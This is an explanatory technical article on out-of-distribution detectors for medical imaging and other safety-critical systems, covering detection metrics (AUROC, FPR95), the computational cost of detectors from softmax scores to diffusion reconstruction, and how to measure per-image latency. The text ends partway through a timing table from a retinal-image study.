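# Speed and accuracy of out-of-distribution detectors in medicine and other safety-critical uses

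## What an out-of-distribution detector does

An out-of-distribution detector is a program that flags inputs that do not resemble a machine-learning model's training data. This matters because most models return an answer for any input.

Diabetic retinopathy is a complication of diabetes that can end in blindness. A model that screens for it might sort photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, into "healthy" and "referable", which means that a specialist should see the patient. If the model receives a chest X-ray, it will still put the image in one of these two categories, possibly with a probability of 95%, because it has no others. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a timing study by staff of the medical-AI company VUNO, lists chest X-rays among the stray images that can enter retinal workflows.

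A diagnostic model can assign a high probability to a diagnosis even when the image fits none of its options, because of how it calculates probabilities. The network that does the medical task, known as the backbone, extracts numerical features from the image and turns them into one raw score per diagnosis. A softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each raw score and divides by the total, so the probabilities add up to 100%. If a chest X-ray produces raw scores of 1 for "healthy" and 4 for "referable", the model returns e⁴/(e¹ + e⁴), about 95%, for "referable". Raw scores of −9 and −6 would give the same 95%, because the result depends only on the gap between the scores. Any sign in the raw scores that the image fits neither diagnosis is therefore lost. The standard retinal model described in *Uncertainty-inspired open set learning for retinal anomaly identification* gives the most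 probable disease as the diagnosis, with no indication of how reliable it is.

A classifier can be highly confident about images unlike those it was trained on. Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2021), in *Distributional Shifts in Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, found that a standard classifier labelled everyday photographs "referable" with high confidence. Confidence can even be higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of medical benchmarks for these detectors, trained a network to recognise surgical instruments in videos of human gallbladder operations. When it labelled familiar images "grasper", it gave that label an average probability of 79%. When it gave the same label to images of robotic instruments in pig kidney surgery, the average was 94%.

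An input is in-distribution if it resembles the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it differs from that data in a way that makes the model's output unreliable. The definition includes unreliability because every new image differs from the training images somehow. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) notes that there is no generally accepted precise definition of OOD. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) compares two inputs to a model for chest X-rays, a slice from a chest CT scan and a chest X-ray with poor contrast. Both show the disease the model is meant to detect, but in an unfamiliar form. Any output for the CT slice is meaningless, whereas the model might still read the low-contrast X-ray correctly.

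Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs differ from the training data to varying degrees. Far-OOD inputs are of a different kind altogether, such as a chest X-ray in a queue of retinal photographs. *A knee cannot have lung disease* (2022) gives another example, in which a chest model diagnoses a knee X-ray with lung disease. The paper attributes such mistakes to ordinary causes, such as mixed-up labels when a patient has had several body parts X-rayed. Near-OOD inputs differ only slightly from the training data, as with a head CT with an artefact or a retinal photograph from an unfamiliar source. They can also be patient records rather than images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (2021), Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues used intensive-care records, and one of their near-OOD groups was patients with COVID-19, a disease absent from the training records. They consider near-OOD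 cases both more relevant to medicine and harder to detect.

The boundary between near and far is a convention too. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark built on everyday images, labels inputs "near" if they contain new classes of object and "far" if they also have an obvious change of style. Gutbrod and colleagues modify this rule for medicine. They count CT scans as near-OOD for a model trained on MRI scans of the same group of people, even though the possible diagnoses are the same, because the change of scanner is large enough to make the model's answers doubtful.

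### Score, threshold and two kinds of error

A detector gives each input *x* a score *s(x)*, usually defined so that a higher score means a more suspicious input, and flags the input as OOD when the score exceeds a threshold *τ*. The simplest score is one minus the highest probability in the backbone's output. The chest X-ray model in *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* has a check of this type, which flags an image when the model's highest probability is too low. This check can miss OOD inputs because, as the softmax arithmetic above shows, a stray image can receive a diagnosis with 95% probability, which gives it a score of only 0.05. Other detectors use the backbone's internal features or run a second network, which takes more computing time.

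A detector can make two kinds of error at any threshold. It can miss an OOD input, in which case the system passes on an unreliable diagnosis, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging an in-distribution input. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

Nandy and colleagues measured how detection rates vary with the score and the kind of input. They set each threshold so that 5% of the familiar retinal photographs triggered a false alarm. At that setting, the plain classifier's own uncertainty flagged between 0.3% and 1.7% of the images that were not retinas, which is worse than the 5% that random flagging would have caught. They then trained a separate detector, using everyday photographs and 1,200 retinal images from a second source as examples of what to flag. It caught 98% to 100% of the non-retinal images and 91% of further retinal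 images from that second source. On retinal photographs from two sources not used in its training, it caught 17% and 21%. The trained detector nearly solved the far-OOD problem, but it solved the near-OOD problem only where it had already seen examples of the same shift.

The false-alarm rate a clinic can tolerate depends on how rare out-of-distribution images are. Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 valid retinal photographs and 10 out-of-distribution images, and its detector catches nine of the 10 with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Of the 59 images it flags, 50 are false alarms. The review *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* notes that the consequences of screening thresholds in general vary with prevalence and with the capacity to follow up, so a threshold chosen on a development dataset may be wrong after deployment.

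### AUROC and FPR95 on ten images

Researchers usually compare detectors with two summary metrics. To see how they work, suppose a detector for the retinal model scores five familiar retinal photographs and five OOD images as follows.

| Image | Group | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal photograph A | In-distribution | 0.05 |
| Retinal photograph B | In-distribution | 0.10 |
| Retinal photograph C | In-distribution | 0.20 |
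| Retinal photograph from an unfamiliar camera | OOD (near) | 0.25 |
| Retinal photograph D | In-distribution | 0.30 |
| Retinal photograph E | In-distribution | 0.60 |
| Photograph of the outside of an eye | OOD (far) | 0.65 |
| Photograph of a skin lesion | OOD (far) | 0.70 |
| Brain scan | OOD (far) | 0.85 |
| Chest X-ray | OOD (far) | 0.95 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches four of the five OOD images, misses the one from the unfamiliar camera, and raises a false alarm on photograph E.

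AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random in-distribution one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. The table contains 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of one OOD and one in-distribution image. The OOD image has the higher score in 23 of them, and the exceptions are the unfamiliar camera's photograph paired with D and with E. The AUROC is therefore 23/25, or 92%.

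FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold where the detector reaches a true-positive rate of 95%, and lower is better. Its value depends on which class counts as positive. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) counts OOD inputs as positive. Under that definition, the detector must catch at least 95% of the OOD images, which here means all five. The threshold must drop to just below 0.25, where photographs D and E trigger false alarms, so FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%.

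*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) treats in-distribution inputs as the positives. Under this convention, the detector must accept all five familiar photographs, so the threshold rises to 0.60. A false positive is an OOD image that the detector accepts. It accepts only the one from the unfamiliar camera, so FPR95 is 1/5, or 20%. With the same detector and the same ten scores, FPR95 has changed from a rate of false alarms to a rate of misses.

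Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers treat in-distribution data as the positive class, some treat OOD data as positive, and some don't state which they use. Some papers mix the two conventions. Gutbrod and colleagues, for example, treat OOD as the positive class but define FPR95 at the threshold where 95% of the in-distribution data is classified correctly. The choice does not affect AUROC, because swapping the classes and reversing the scores does not change how each pair is ranked.

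AUROC has a different drawback. It averages over all thresholds, but a working detector needs one threshold, fixed before anyone knows which unfamiliar inputs it will meet. A good average does not guarantee a good result at that threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested this with ODIN, a detector that slightly alters each input before measuring the backbone's confidence. With the threshold set to give 5% false alarms, ODIN missed 4% of the images in one unfamiliar dataset and 51% in another, a collection of house numbers, even though its AUROC on the house numbers was 90%. The researchers call the threshold a safety-critical design choice and point out that a miss and a false alarm may not be equally harmful.

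### What follows a flag

A detector's flag has no effect unless someone has decided beforehand what it triggers. That decision also determines how useful a late flag is.

Often the system withholds its output for a flagged input. Hong and colleagues want this done for any input of the wrong type or body part, because any diagnosis would be meaningless. IDx-DR, an autonomous screening device for diabetic retinopathy, can similarly return "insufficient quality" instead of "detected" or "not detected", according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*. This is a check on image quality rather than an OOD detector, but it has the same practical effect. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI based diagnostic system*, the report of the device's main clinical trial, names instantaneous feedback on image quality as a requirement for use in primary care. With that feedback, the operator can take another photograph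 while the patient is still in the chair, whereas a flag raised an hour later may mean a second appointment.

If a diagnosis is still possible, the case can go to a person. Nandy and colleagues discard non-retinal images but forward unfamiliar retinal images to human graders. *MultiRetNet*, a proposed system for grading retinal disease, would send low-confidence cases to a senior reviewer before any referral. A delay of a minute matters little here, as long as the flag arrives before the referral. Even a flag that arrives days later has some use, because a physician can label the case and engineers can add it to the next round of training. But it can't help a patient who has already been misdiagnosed, which is why Zadorozhny and colleagues want atypical patients flagged in real time.

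When a machine acts on its own, there is less time to respond to a detector's flag. In *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection for safer robotically guided retinal microsurgery*, a probe measures distances inside the eye, and the system should reject unsuitable signals before using them to estimate distance. Vehicles usually respond by entering a safe state, which takes time to find. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) gives the examples of an empty flat roof for a drone and a vacant road shoulder for a car. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) points out that a fallback carried out naively can add hazards, so landing on the spot may be worse than flying on. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), cutting the power can also make a robot drop its load or lose its balance. The survey adds that handing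 control to a human requires a bounded delay. The detector therefore has to raise its flag early enough for the machine to complete the whole manoeuvre, for example before a drone has passed the last free roof.

Speed therefore matters too, but AUROC and FPR95 don't measure it, and faster detectors may score worse on them. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025), which introduces a new detector, reports that among the methods it timed, slower ones tended to have higher AUROC. It argues that inference time is not always critical in medicine, so better detection can justify a longer wait. When should a hospital or an engineer prefer a detector that catches more bad inputs but takes longer on each one?

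## Where a detector's running time comes from

The backbone has to process every image anyway to produce a diagnosis, so a detector's running time is the time it adds to that forward pass. The added computation ranges from a few thousand arithmetic operations to thousands of runs of a second network.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, counted the operations that several detectors add to ResNet-50, a common image classifier. They used ImageNet, a training set of about 1.3 million everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. By their count, one forward pass takes about 8 billion operations per image, and the detectors add between almost nothing and three times that amount.

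### Scores from a single forward pass

The fastest detectors calculate their score from numbers the backbone has already produced. One such score is the maximum softmax probability, the confidence score described earlier. The maximum-logit and energy scores use the raw scores (logits) instead.

In the table, *fᵢ(x)* is the logit of class *i* and *pᵢ(x)* is its probability. As before, a higher score means a more suspicious input. The last two columns use the two sets of raw scores from the chest X-ray example.

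| Detector | Score | Logits 1 and 4 | Logits −9 and −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 − maxᵢ pᵢ(x) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Maximum logit | −maxᵢ fᵢ(x) | −4 | 6 |
| Energy | −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)) | −4.05 | 5.95 |

The softmax score is the same for both images, while the maximum-logit and energy scores make the second image look far more suspicious. That helps only if unfamiliar images produce low logits, and some produce high ones. Energy differs from the maximum logit mainly when several classes have similar logits. If both logits were 4, the maximum-logit score would stay at −4 but the energy would fall to −4.69.

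None of these scores requires stored training data or another run of the network. Lee and colleagues count about 3,000 extra operations per image for the softmax score, or three for each class. This is less than a millionth of the operations in the forward pass.

### Distances to stored training data

ResNet-50 extracts a feature vector *z* of 2,048 numbers from each image. Distance-based detectors compare *z* with the feature vectors of the training images.

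The Mahalanobis detector stores only a statistical description of the training data. Before deployment, engineers run the training images through the backbone and calculate the mean feature vector *μᵢ* of each class. They also calculate a covariance matrix *C*, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The score of a new image is its squared distance to the nearest class mean, scaled by the normal variation in each direction:

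s(x) = minᵢ (z − μᵢ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μᵢ)

Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An image 5 units from the mean on the first feature scores (5/1)² = 25. An image 5 units from the mean on the second scores (5/10)² = 0.25, because deviations of that size are common for that feature.

For ImageNet, the stored description consists of 1,000 means and one matrix of 2,048 × 2,048 numbers, about 25 megabytes in all. Lee and colleagues found that a variant of this detector adds 113% of a forward pass to the computation, mostly because it repeats a large matrix multiplication for each of the 1,000 classes. If a programmer multiplies out the formula, the product C⁻¹z has to be computed only once per image, and the added computation falls to roughly 0.2% of a forward pass. For a retinal model with two classes, the detector would add about that little even with the repetition.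 The operation count therefore depends on the implementation and the task as well as the method.

The k-nearest-neighbour detector keeps the feature vector of every training image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), which introduced this version, uses an exact search by Euclidean (straight-line) distance. The detector scales *z* to length one, measures its distance to every stored vector, and takes the distance to the *k*-th closest as its score:

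s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Here z₍ₖ₎ is the *k*-th closest stored vector. Lee and colleagues set *k* to 200 for ImageNet. Using the 200th neighbour instead of the closest prevents a single odd training image from making an unfamiliar input look normal. Unlike the Mahalanobis detector, this detector does not assume that each class forms a single, roughly elliptical cloud.

However, both search time and memory grow in proportion to the training set. For ImageNet, the search adds 64% to the time of a forward pass, and the stored vectors need 10.5 gigabytes. For a hospital model with 100,000 training images and the same number of features, the search would add about 5% and the vectors would need about 0.8 gigabytes.

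Running time rises further if the detector has to judge each part of an image separately, for example to find a strange object in a street scene. Each image then has one feature vector per location, and each vector requires its own search. According to *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022), the running time depends on the number of stored vectors, the number of locations and the length of each vector. To reduce it, the paper proposes storing only a sample of the training vectors. It tested samples of 1,000 to 100,000 vectors and found that several ways of choosing them worked well, provided the sample was large enough.

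### Changing the input and running the network again

ODIN, the detector whose threshold behaved unevenly in the tests by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, runs the backbone twice. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced it as two changes to the softmax score, only one of which takes much time.

The cheap change is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant *T* before the softmax:

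Sᵢ(x; T) = exp(fᵢ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T)

With *T* = 1,000, logits of 1 and 4 give "referable" a probability of 50.07% instead of 95%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that ODIN's scores therefore lie close to 1/*N* when there are *N* classes. The small remaining differences reflect how far the highest logit exceeds the others. With only two classes, scaling does not change how images rank, because the probability still depends only on the gap between the two logits.

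The expensive change is a perturbation of the image, which takes three steps:

1. A forward pass gives the most probable class, *ŷ*. This can be the same pass that produces the diagnosis.
2. A backward pass works from the output back to the image and calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the probability of *ŷ*. ODIN then shifts every pixel by a small amount *ε* in the direction that raises this probability: x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S_ŷ(x; T)).
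3. A second forward pass processes the altered image x̃, and the score is 1 − maxᵢ Sᵢ(x̃; T).

The perturbation helps because it tends to raise the network's confidence more on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (2021) applies ODIN's perturbation to photographs of skin, then searches the network's layers for unusual patterns of activity.

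Sources disagree about how much computation this takes. Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, say it takes at least three times as much time, computation and energy as an ordinary prediction. Lee and colleagues say it adds 300%, for a total of four times. The difference probably comes from the backward pass. A full backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, because it calculates gradients for the network's weights as well as for the signals between its layers. ODIN does not use the weight gradients, so a program that skips them brings the total closer to three times an ordinary prediction. Grcić, Bevandić and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection by Robust Learning on Synthetic Negative Data*, measured a threefold slow-down on road scenes.

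Macêdo and colleagues point out that the original Mahalanobis detector included the same perturbation. It also combined distances from several layers of the network. Two papers that report a time for "Mahalanobis" may therefore describe procedures whose running times differ by more than a factor of two.

### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

An ensemble consists of several networks that engineers have trained for the same task from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree on images that resemble the training data and to diverge on others. The detector averages their probabilities and applies the softmax score to the average. For *M* networks:

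s(x) = 1 − maxᵢ (1/M) Σₘ pᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾(x)

Suppose three networks give the chest X-ray a 95%, 20% and 50% probability of being "referable". The average is 55%, so the score is 0.45, whereas the first network alone would have given it 0.05. Using *M* networks requires *M* forward passes, one of which replaces the backbone's own.

Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units. Engineers normally use it only during training, but this method keeps it on afterwards. The same image goes through the network *K* times, with different units switched off each time, and the detector averages the *K* results as before. Grcić and colleagues found that two passes added 45.8 milliseconds to a baseline of 46.5, almost exactly the time one more pass takes. If dropout affects only the last few layers, the program can run the earlier layers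 once and repeat only the rest.

### Comparing a trained network with an untrained copy

The detector in *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* leaves the backbone alone and passes its features to a set of small additional networks. These are Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs). In an ordinary network, each unit adds up its inputs and puts the sum through a fixed function. In a KAN, every connection between an input and an output has an adjustable curve of its own, known as its activation function, and each output is the sum of the curves that lead to it:

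yⱼ = Σᵢ φᵢⱼ(zᵢ), with φᵢⱼ(zᵢ) = Σₖ cᵢⱼₖ Bₖ(zᵢ)

Each *Bₖ* is a bump that is zero outside a short interval, and training adjusts its height *cᵢⱼₖ*. If a feature has the value 0.3 in a training image, training on that image changes the curve near 0.3 and barely changes it elsewhere. The changes to the curve therefore show which values occurred in the training data.

To read this record, engineers start with two identical KANs and train only one of them. For each new image, the detector runs both and takes the absolute difference between every curve and its untrained counterpart:

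Δᵢⱼ = |φᵢⱼ(zᵢ) after training − φᵢⱼ(zᵢ) before training|

A familiar image falls mostly on stretches of curve that training has changed, so its differences are large, while an unfamiliar image falls mostly on unchanged stretches, so its differences are close to zero. The detector takes the median of all the differences. A few of the random starting heights may happen to equal their trained values, which would make a familiar image look unfamiliar on those curves, but this hardly affects the median.

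Each curve responds to only one feature, which leaves a blind spot for unusual combinations. Suppose the training photographs include dark ones and blurred ones, but none that are both. A dark and blurred photograph would seem familiar, since each property on its own is common in the training data. The solution is to divide the training data into groups, or partitions, and to train a separate KAN on each. In this example, one KAN would train on the dark, sharp photographs and another on the bright, blurred ones. A dark and blurred photograph then matches only half of what either KAN has recorded. The detector calculates the median for each KAN and keeps the highest, since a familiar image should closely match one group:

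familiarity(x) = maxₘ medianᵢⱼ Δᵢⱼ⁽ᵐ⁾(x)

The method flags the image if this number is too low. It needs multiple partitions to work well. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small everyday images, one partition gave an AUROC of 46%, which is worse than chance, while ten gave 94%.

A detector with *P* partitions would need a trained and an untrained KAN for each, or 2*P* in total. If all the KANs start from the same random values, they can share one untrained copy, which reduces the total to *P* + 1. The paper used 10 partitions for CIFAR-10, 30 for two tests on intensive-care records and 1,000 for ImageNet, so each input runs through 11, 31 or 1,001 KANs.

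These networks are much smaller than a typical backbone. The number of adjustable heights is roughly the number of inputs times the number of outputs times the number of bumps per curve, so a KAN with 512 inputs, ten outputs and 100 bumps per curve has about half a million. For ImageNet, the researchers cut the outputs of each KAN from 1,000 to ten by grouping the classes at random, since a KAN that trains on a single class has a much simpler task. Larger images don't necessarily make the detector slower, because the backbone condenses them first, in one case from about 150,000 pixel values to 512 features. The type of curve also affects running time. The paper cites work in which a simpler bump made a KAN's forward pass about 3.3 times as fast.

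### Adding noise and reconstructing the image

Reconstruction detectors copy an image and measure how much the copy differs from the original. They traditionally use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it in a single pass. An autoencoder trained only on retinal photographs should rebuild those well and a chest X-ray badly. It is hard to choose how strongly to compress, because too much compression makes even retinal photographs come out badly and too little lets the network copy any image.

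Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, replaced compression with noise. A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from images in many small steps. It can generate a new image from pure noise or fill in what added noise has obscured in an existing one, and in both cases the result resembles its training data. A model trained on retinal photographs would therefore restore a noisy retinal photograph fairly faithfully but distort a noisy chest X-ray. Adding more noise has the same effect as compressing more strongly, and the user can change the amount of noise without retraining the network.

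The researchers did not have to pick one noise level, because their detector uses 100 of them. It processes an image *x* as follows:

1. It mixes the image with random noise *ε* at level *t*, where *t* runs from 10 to 1,000 in steps of 10: xₜ = √āₜ · x + √(1 − āₜ) · ε. The factor *āₜ* falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as *t* rises, so at the top level almost nothing of the original remains.
2. The diffusion model removes the noise step by step until it reaches a clean image.
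3. The detector compares each of the 100 results with the original in two ways. One is the mean squared difference between pixels. The other, LPIPS, is the difference between the features that a separate image network extracts from the two pictures, which corresponds better to what people see as similar.
4. It converts each of the 200 measurements into a number of standard deviations above or below the normal value for familiar images at that noise level. The average of these 200 numbers is the score.

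Almost all the time goes into the second step. With the plain procedure, an image at noise level *t* needs *t* denoising steps, and each step is one evaluation of the network. The total for all 100 levels is

10 + 20 + 30 + … + 1,000 = 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10 × 5,050 = 50,500.

A faster sampler, PLMS, covers the 1,000 levels in 100 larger steps. The lowest starting point is now one step from a clean image, the next is two, and the highest is 100. The total becomes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 steps, a tenth of the original figure.

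Graham and colleagues also tried using fewer starting points. Using every fourth one requires 25 reconstructions and 1 + 5 + 9 + … + 97 = 1,225 evaluations, and using every eighth requires 13 reconstructions and 637 evaluations. On small everyday images, this lowered the AUROC by an average of 0.6 and 1.5 points, respectively.

The diffusion model is a separate network with its own size, so one of these evaluations is not equivalent to one pass through the backbone. Still, this approach is among the slowest because it runs so many of them. An ensemble would need thousands of members to run as many network evaluations per image.

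### Work that can run in parallel

The amount of computation determines the energy use and the load on the hardware, but the delay for one image also depends on how much of the work can run in parallel. The table lists computation and delay separately, with the delay given for hardware that can run all independent work at once.

| Detector | Network runs per image, including the backbone | Longest sequence of runs |
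|---|---|---|
| Softmax, maximum logit, energy | 1 forward pass | 1 |
| Mahalanobis without perturbation, k-nearest neighbours | 1 forward pass, then distances | 1, then distances |
| ODIN | 2 forward passes, 1 backward pass | 3 |
| Ensemble of *M* networks | *M* forward passes | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout with *K* runs | *K* forward passes | 1 |
| KAN detector with *P* partitions | 1 forward pass, then *P* + 1 small networks | 2 |
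| Diffusion with the fast sampler | 1 forward pass and 5,050 evaluations | 100 |

An ensemble of ten networks needs more computation than ODIN but can finish sooner with enough processors. Its members do not depend on one another, so ten processors can run them all in about the time of one pass. Extra processors do little to speed up ODIN on a single image because its passes must run in order. The backward pass needs the result of the first forward pass, and the second forward pass needs the image that was altered using the backward pass.

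The KANs can all run in parallel once the backbone has computed the features. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* gives indirect evidence that this works in practice. With a million training examples, going from one partition to 100 increased total set-up time only from 166 to 173 seconds, which the paper attributes to parallel processing on the graphics card.

The diffusion detector's 100 reconstructions are independent of one another, and Graham and colleagues note that running them in parallel could reduce the total time to that of the longest one. The steps within a reconstruction must still run in order, so the longest takes 100 evaluations in a row, or 1,000 with the plain sampler. With parallel processing, using only every fourth starting point would save three quarters of the computation but almost no time, because the longest remaining reconstruction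 still takes 97 steps. Leaving out the highest noise levels would save time by shortening the longest reconstruction. The researchers found this the better way to save computation on small everyday images, but they expect high noise levels to be more informative on larger images, which would include most medical scans.

The diffusion detector's one timing advantage is that it can start at the same time as the backbone, because it works directly on the image. Distance-based detectors and KANs need the backbone's features first.

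### Memory and set-up time

A fast detector can still need more storage or memory than the available device has. In the count by Lee and colleagues, the k-nearest-neighbour detector performs fewer operations than the Mahalanobis variant but needs about 420 times as much storage. Running all members of an ensemble at once multiplies the memory needed for the network by the number of members. ODIN stores almost nothing permanently, but it has to hold the intermediate results of the first forward pass in memory until the backward pass has used them.

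Set-up happens before deployment, so it doesn't delay any patient. Distance-based detectors need one pass of the backbone over the training data. For a million examples, *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* reports 142 seconds for k-nearest neighbours and 166 seconds for its own detector with ten partitions, which includes training the KANs. Diffusion models and ensembles require far more training. Graham and colleagues dropped one competing method from their medical comparison because it required training five generative models and had shown no benefit over a single model on everyday images.

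ODIN needs no training, but someone has to choose the size of its perturbation. According to *Generalized ODIN* (2020), the original procedure tries 21 values on a mixture of familiar and OOD images and repeats the search for each OOD dataset. A hospital can't run this search for inputs it has not anticipated, so *Generalized ODIN* proposes one that uses only familiar images.

Set-up can also require data that the hospital doesn't have. If the hospital buys a diagnostic model without the training images, it cannot calculate class means or store feature vectors unless the supplier provides them. If the supplier later retrains the backbone, the features change, and the engineers have to repeat the set-up of every detector that uses them.

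## How the inference time of one sample is measured

Operation counts help explain why one detector is slower than another, but they don't show how many milliseconds a detector takes to process an image. That time also depends on the hardware, the code and whatever else the computer is doing, so researchers have to run the detector and time it. Published times are often hard to compare because "inference time" can refer to several different quantities.

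Latency is the time from the arrival of one input to the detector's output for it. Amortised time is the total time taken to process many inputs divided by their number, and throughput is the number of inputs processed per second. A change that improves throughput can worsen latency, usually because of batching, in which a graphics processor (GPU) processes several images together to use more of its hardware.

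Suppose a GPU spends 8 milliseconds (ms) on overhead every time it runs a detector, plus 2 ms on each image. A single image then takes 10 ms and a batch of eight takes 24 ms. A new image arrives every 20 ms, and the program either processes each one immediately or waits until it has eight.

| | One image at a time | Batches of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised time | 10 ms | 3 ms |
| Highest possible throughput | 100 images per second | 333 images per second |
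| Shortest latency | 10 ms | 24 ms |
| Mean latency | 10 ms | 94 ms |
| Longest latency | 10 ms | 164 ms |

The first image of each batch waits 140 ms for the other seven to arrive and another 24 ms for the computation. Batching more than triples the maximum throughput, but it also makes the mean latency nine times as long. The amortised time is 3 ms per image, although every image waits at least 24 ms. In a clinic that takes one retinal photograph every five minutes, the first image would wait 35 minutes for the batch to fill.

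Batching can also reduce latency if the images arrive together, as the slices of a CT scan may. Processing eight waiting images one at a time would give latencies from 10 to 80 ms, with a mean of 45 ms, whereas a batch would return all eight results after 24 ms. A test should therefore present images as they will arrive in practice.

Many papers report only amortised time. Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026) point out in *COMBOOD* that research on OOD detection has largely neglected inference time. They measured it in batches of 128 images and gave the average per image. Luan and colleagues divided the total time by the size of the test set. The COMBOOD method adds a Mahalanobis score to a nearest-neighbour score. The two calculations can run in parallel, so Rajasekaran and colleagues timed both and recorded the longer time. This equals the true time only if neither calculation slows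 the other down, which is doubtful when they share one GPU.

Latency also varies between inputs. Tail latency describes the slowest cases, usually as the 95th or 99th percentile, which is the time that 95% or 99% of inputs do not exceed. Worst-case time is the longest the detector could take on any input.

### A sound measurement, step by step

Nataraj, Sogabe and colleagues (2026), in *TransGHOST*, describe an unusually careful timing procedure. Their program is not an OOD detector. It reconstructs the tissue hidden behind instruments in live video of eye surgery by copying it from recent frames. But it too has to deliver each result within a fixed time, and the same steps apply to a detector:

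1. Fix the hardware and the image size. In *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a forward pass through the same network took 44 ms on an ordinary processor (CPU) and 7 ms on a GPU. With smaller images, it took 6 and 3 ms. Without this step, a difference between two detectors may really be a difference between two computers. Other programs can also slow the detector down, so Nataraj and colleagues used a GPU that was otherwise idle. If the detector will share its GPU with the backbone in practice, a second test should include the backbone.

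2. Run the detector several times before starting the clock. The first runs are slow because the program is still loading code and reserving memory. If the first run takes 500 ms and the next 99 take 5 ms each, the mean is about 10 ms, twice the normal time. Nataraj and colleagues discarded eight warm-up runs, and the timings in *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* cover 1,000 samples after 100 warm-up samples.

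3. Use a batch size of one, unless the images will arrive in groups. This prevents an amortised time from passing as a latency.

4. Wait for the GPU to finish before stopping the clock. A program hands work to the GPU and carries on without waiting for the result. If the handover takes 0.5 ms and the computation takes 12 ms, a clock that stops too early shows 0.5 ms. The program should also wait before starting the clock, or unfinished work on the previous image will count towards the next one. Nataraj and colleagues did both for every frame.

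5. Repeat the measurement on many different inputs, because a single image can't reveal that others take longer. It also helps to repeat the whole session. Nataraj and colleagues timed one version of their program in two sessions and got a 95th percentile of 96.5 ms in one and 99 ms in the other. They treat differences of 2 to 3 ms as too small to interpret.

6. Report the median and the high percentiles. A single average can hide a small number of very slow cases.

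The batch size can affect detection quality as well as speed. Lee and colleagues, whose operation counts appear above, also introduced DART, a detector that keeps one average feature vector for the images it has classified as familiar and another for those it has classified as unfamiliar. It updates both as new images arrive. Lee and colleagues usually tested DART on batches of 200 images, half of them OOD. With photographs of places as the OOD images, it reached an AUROC of 96%, but this fell to 69% when the images arrived one at a time after a warm-up set of 20. With photographs of plants and animals, the AUROC fell only from 95% to 94%. The comparison is approximate, because the researchers averaged the AUROC over batches in one test and pooled all the scores in the other. Still, combining DART's detection quality on batches with its latency on single images would be misleading.

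### When to start and stop the clock

Which detector appears faster can depend on what the timing includes. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by VUNO staff, provides an example because it reports the time for each stage separately.

The study compares two ways of separating standard retinal photographs from other images. One calculates 39 hand-crafted features, such as how circular the bright area is and whether the corners are dark, and passes them to a set of 100 decision trees. The other is ResNet-18, a small neural network. The researchers trained both on labelled examples of retinal photographs and of images to reject, including brain scans, chest X-rays and other types of retinal image. Both reached an AUROC of 100% at every resolution, so the choice between them depends largely on speed.

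The researchers timed both methods on 1,000 random test images with a batch size of one. These are the times in milliseconds at the lowest resolution:

| | Loading | Preparing the image or features | Classifying | Total | Total without loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-crafted features, CPU | 15 | 13 | 3 | 31 | 16 |
| Network, CPU | 173 | 4 | 6 | 183 | 10 |
| Network, GPU | 191 | 3 | 3 | 197 | 6 |

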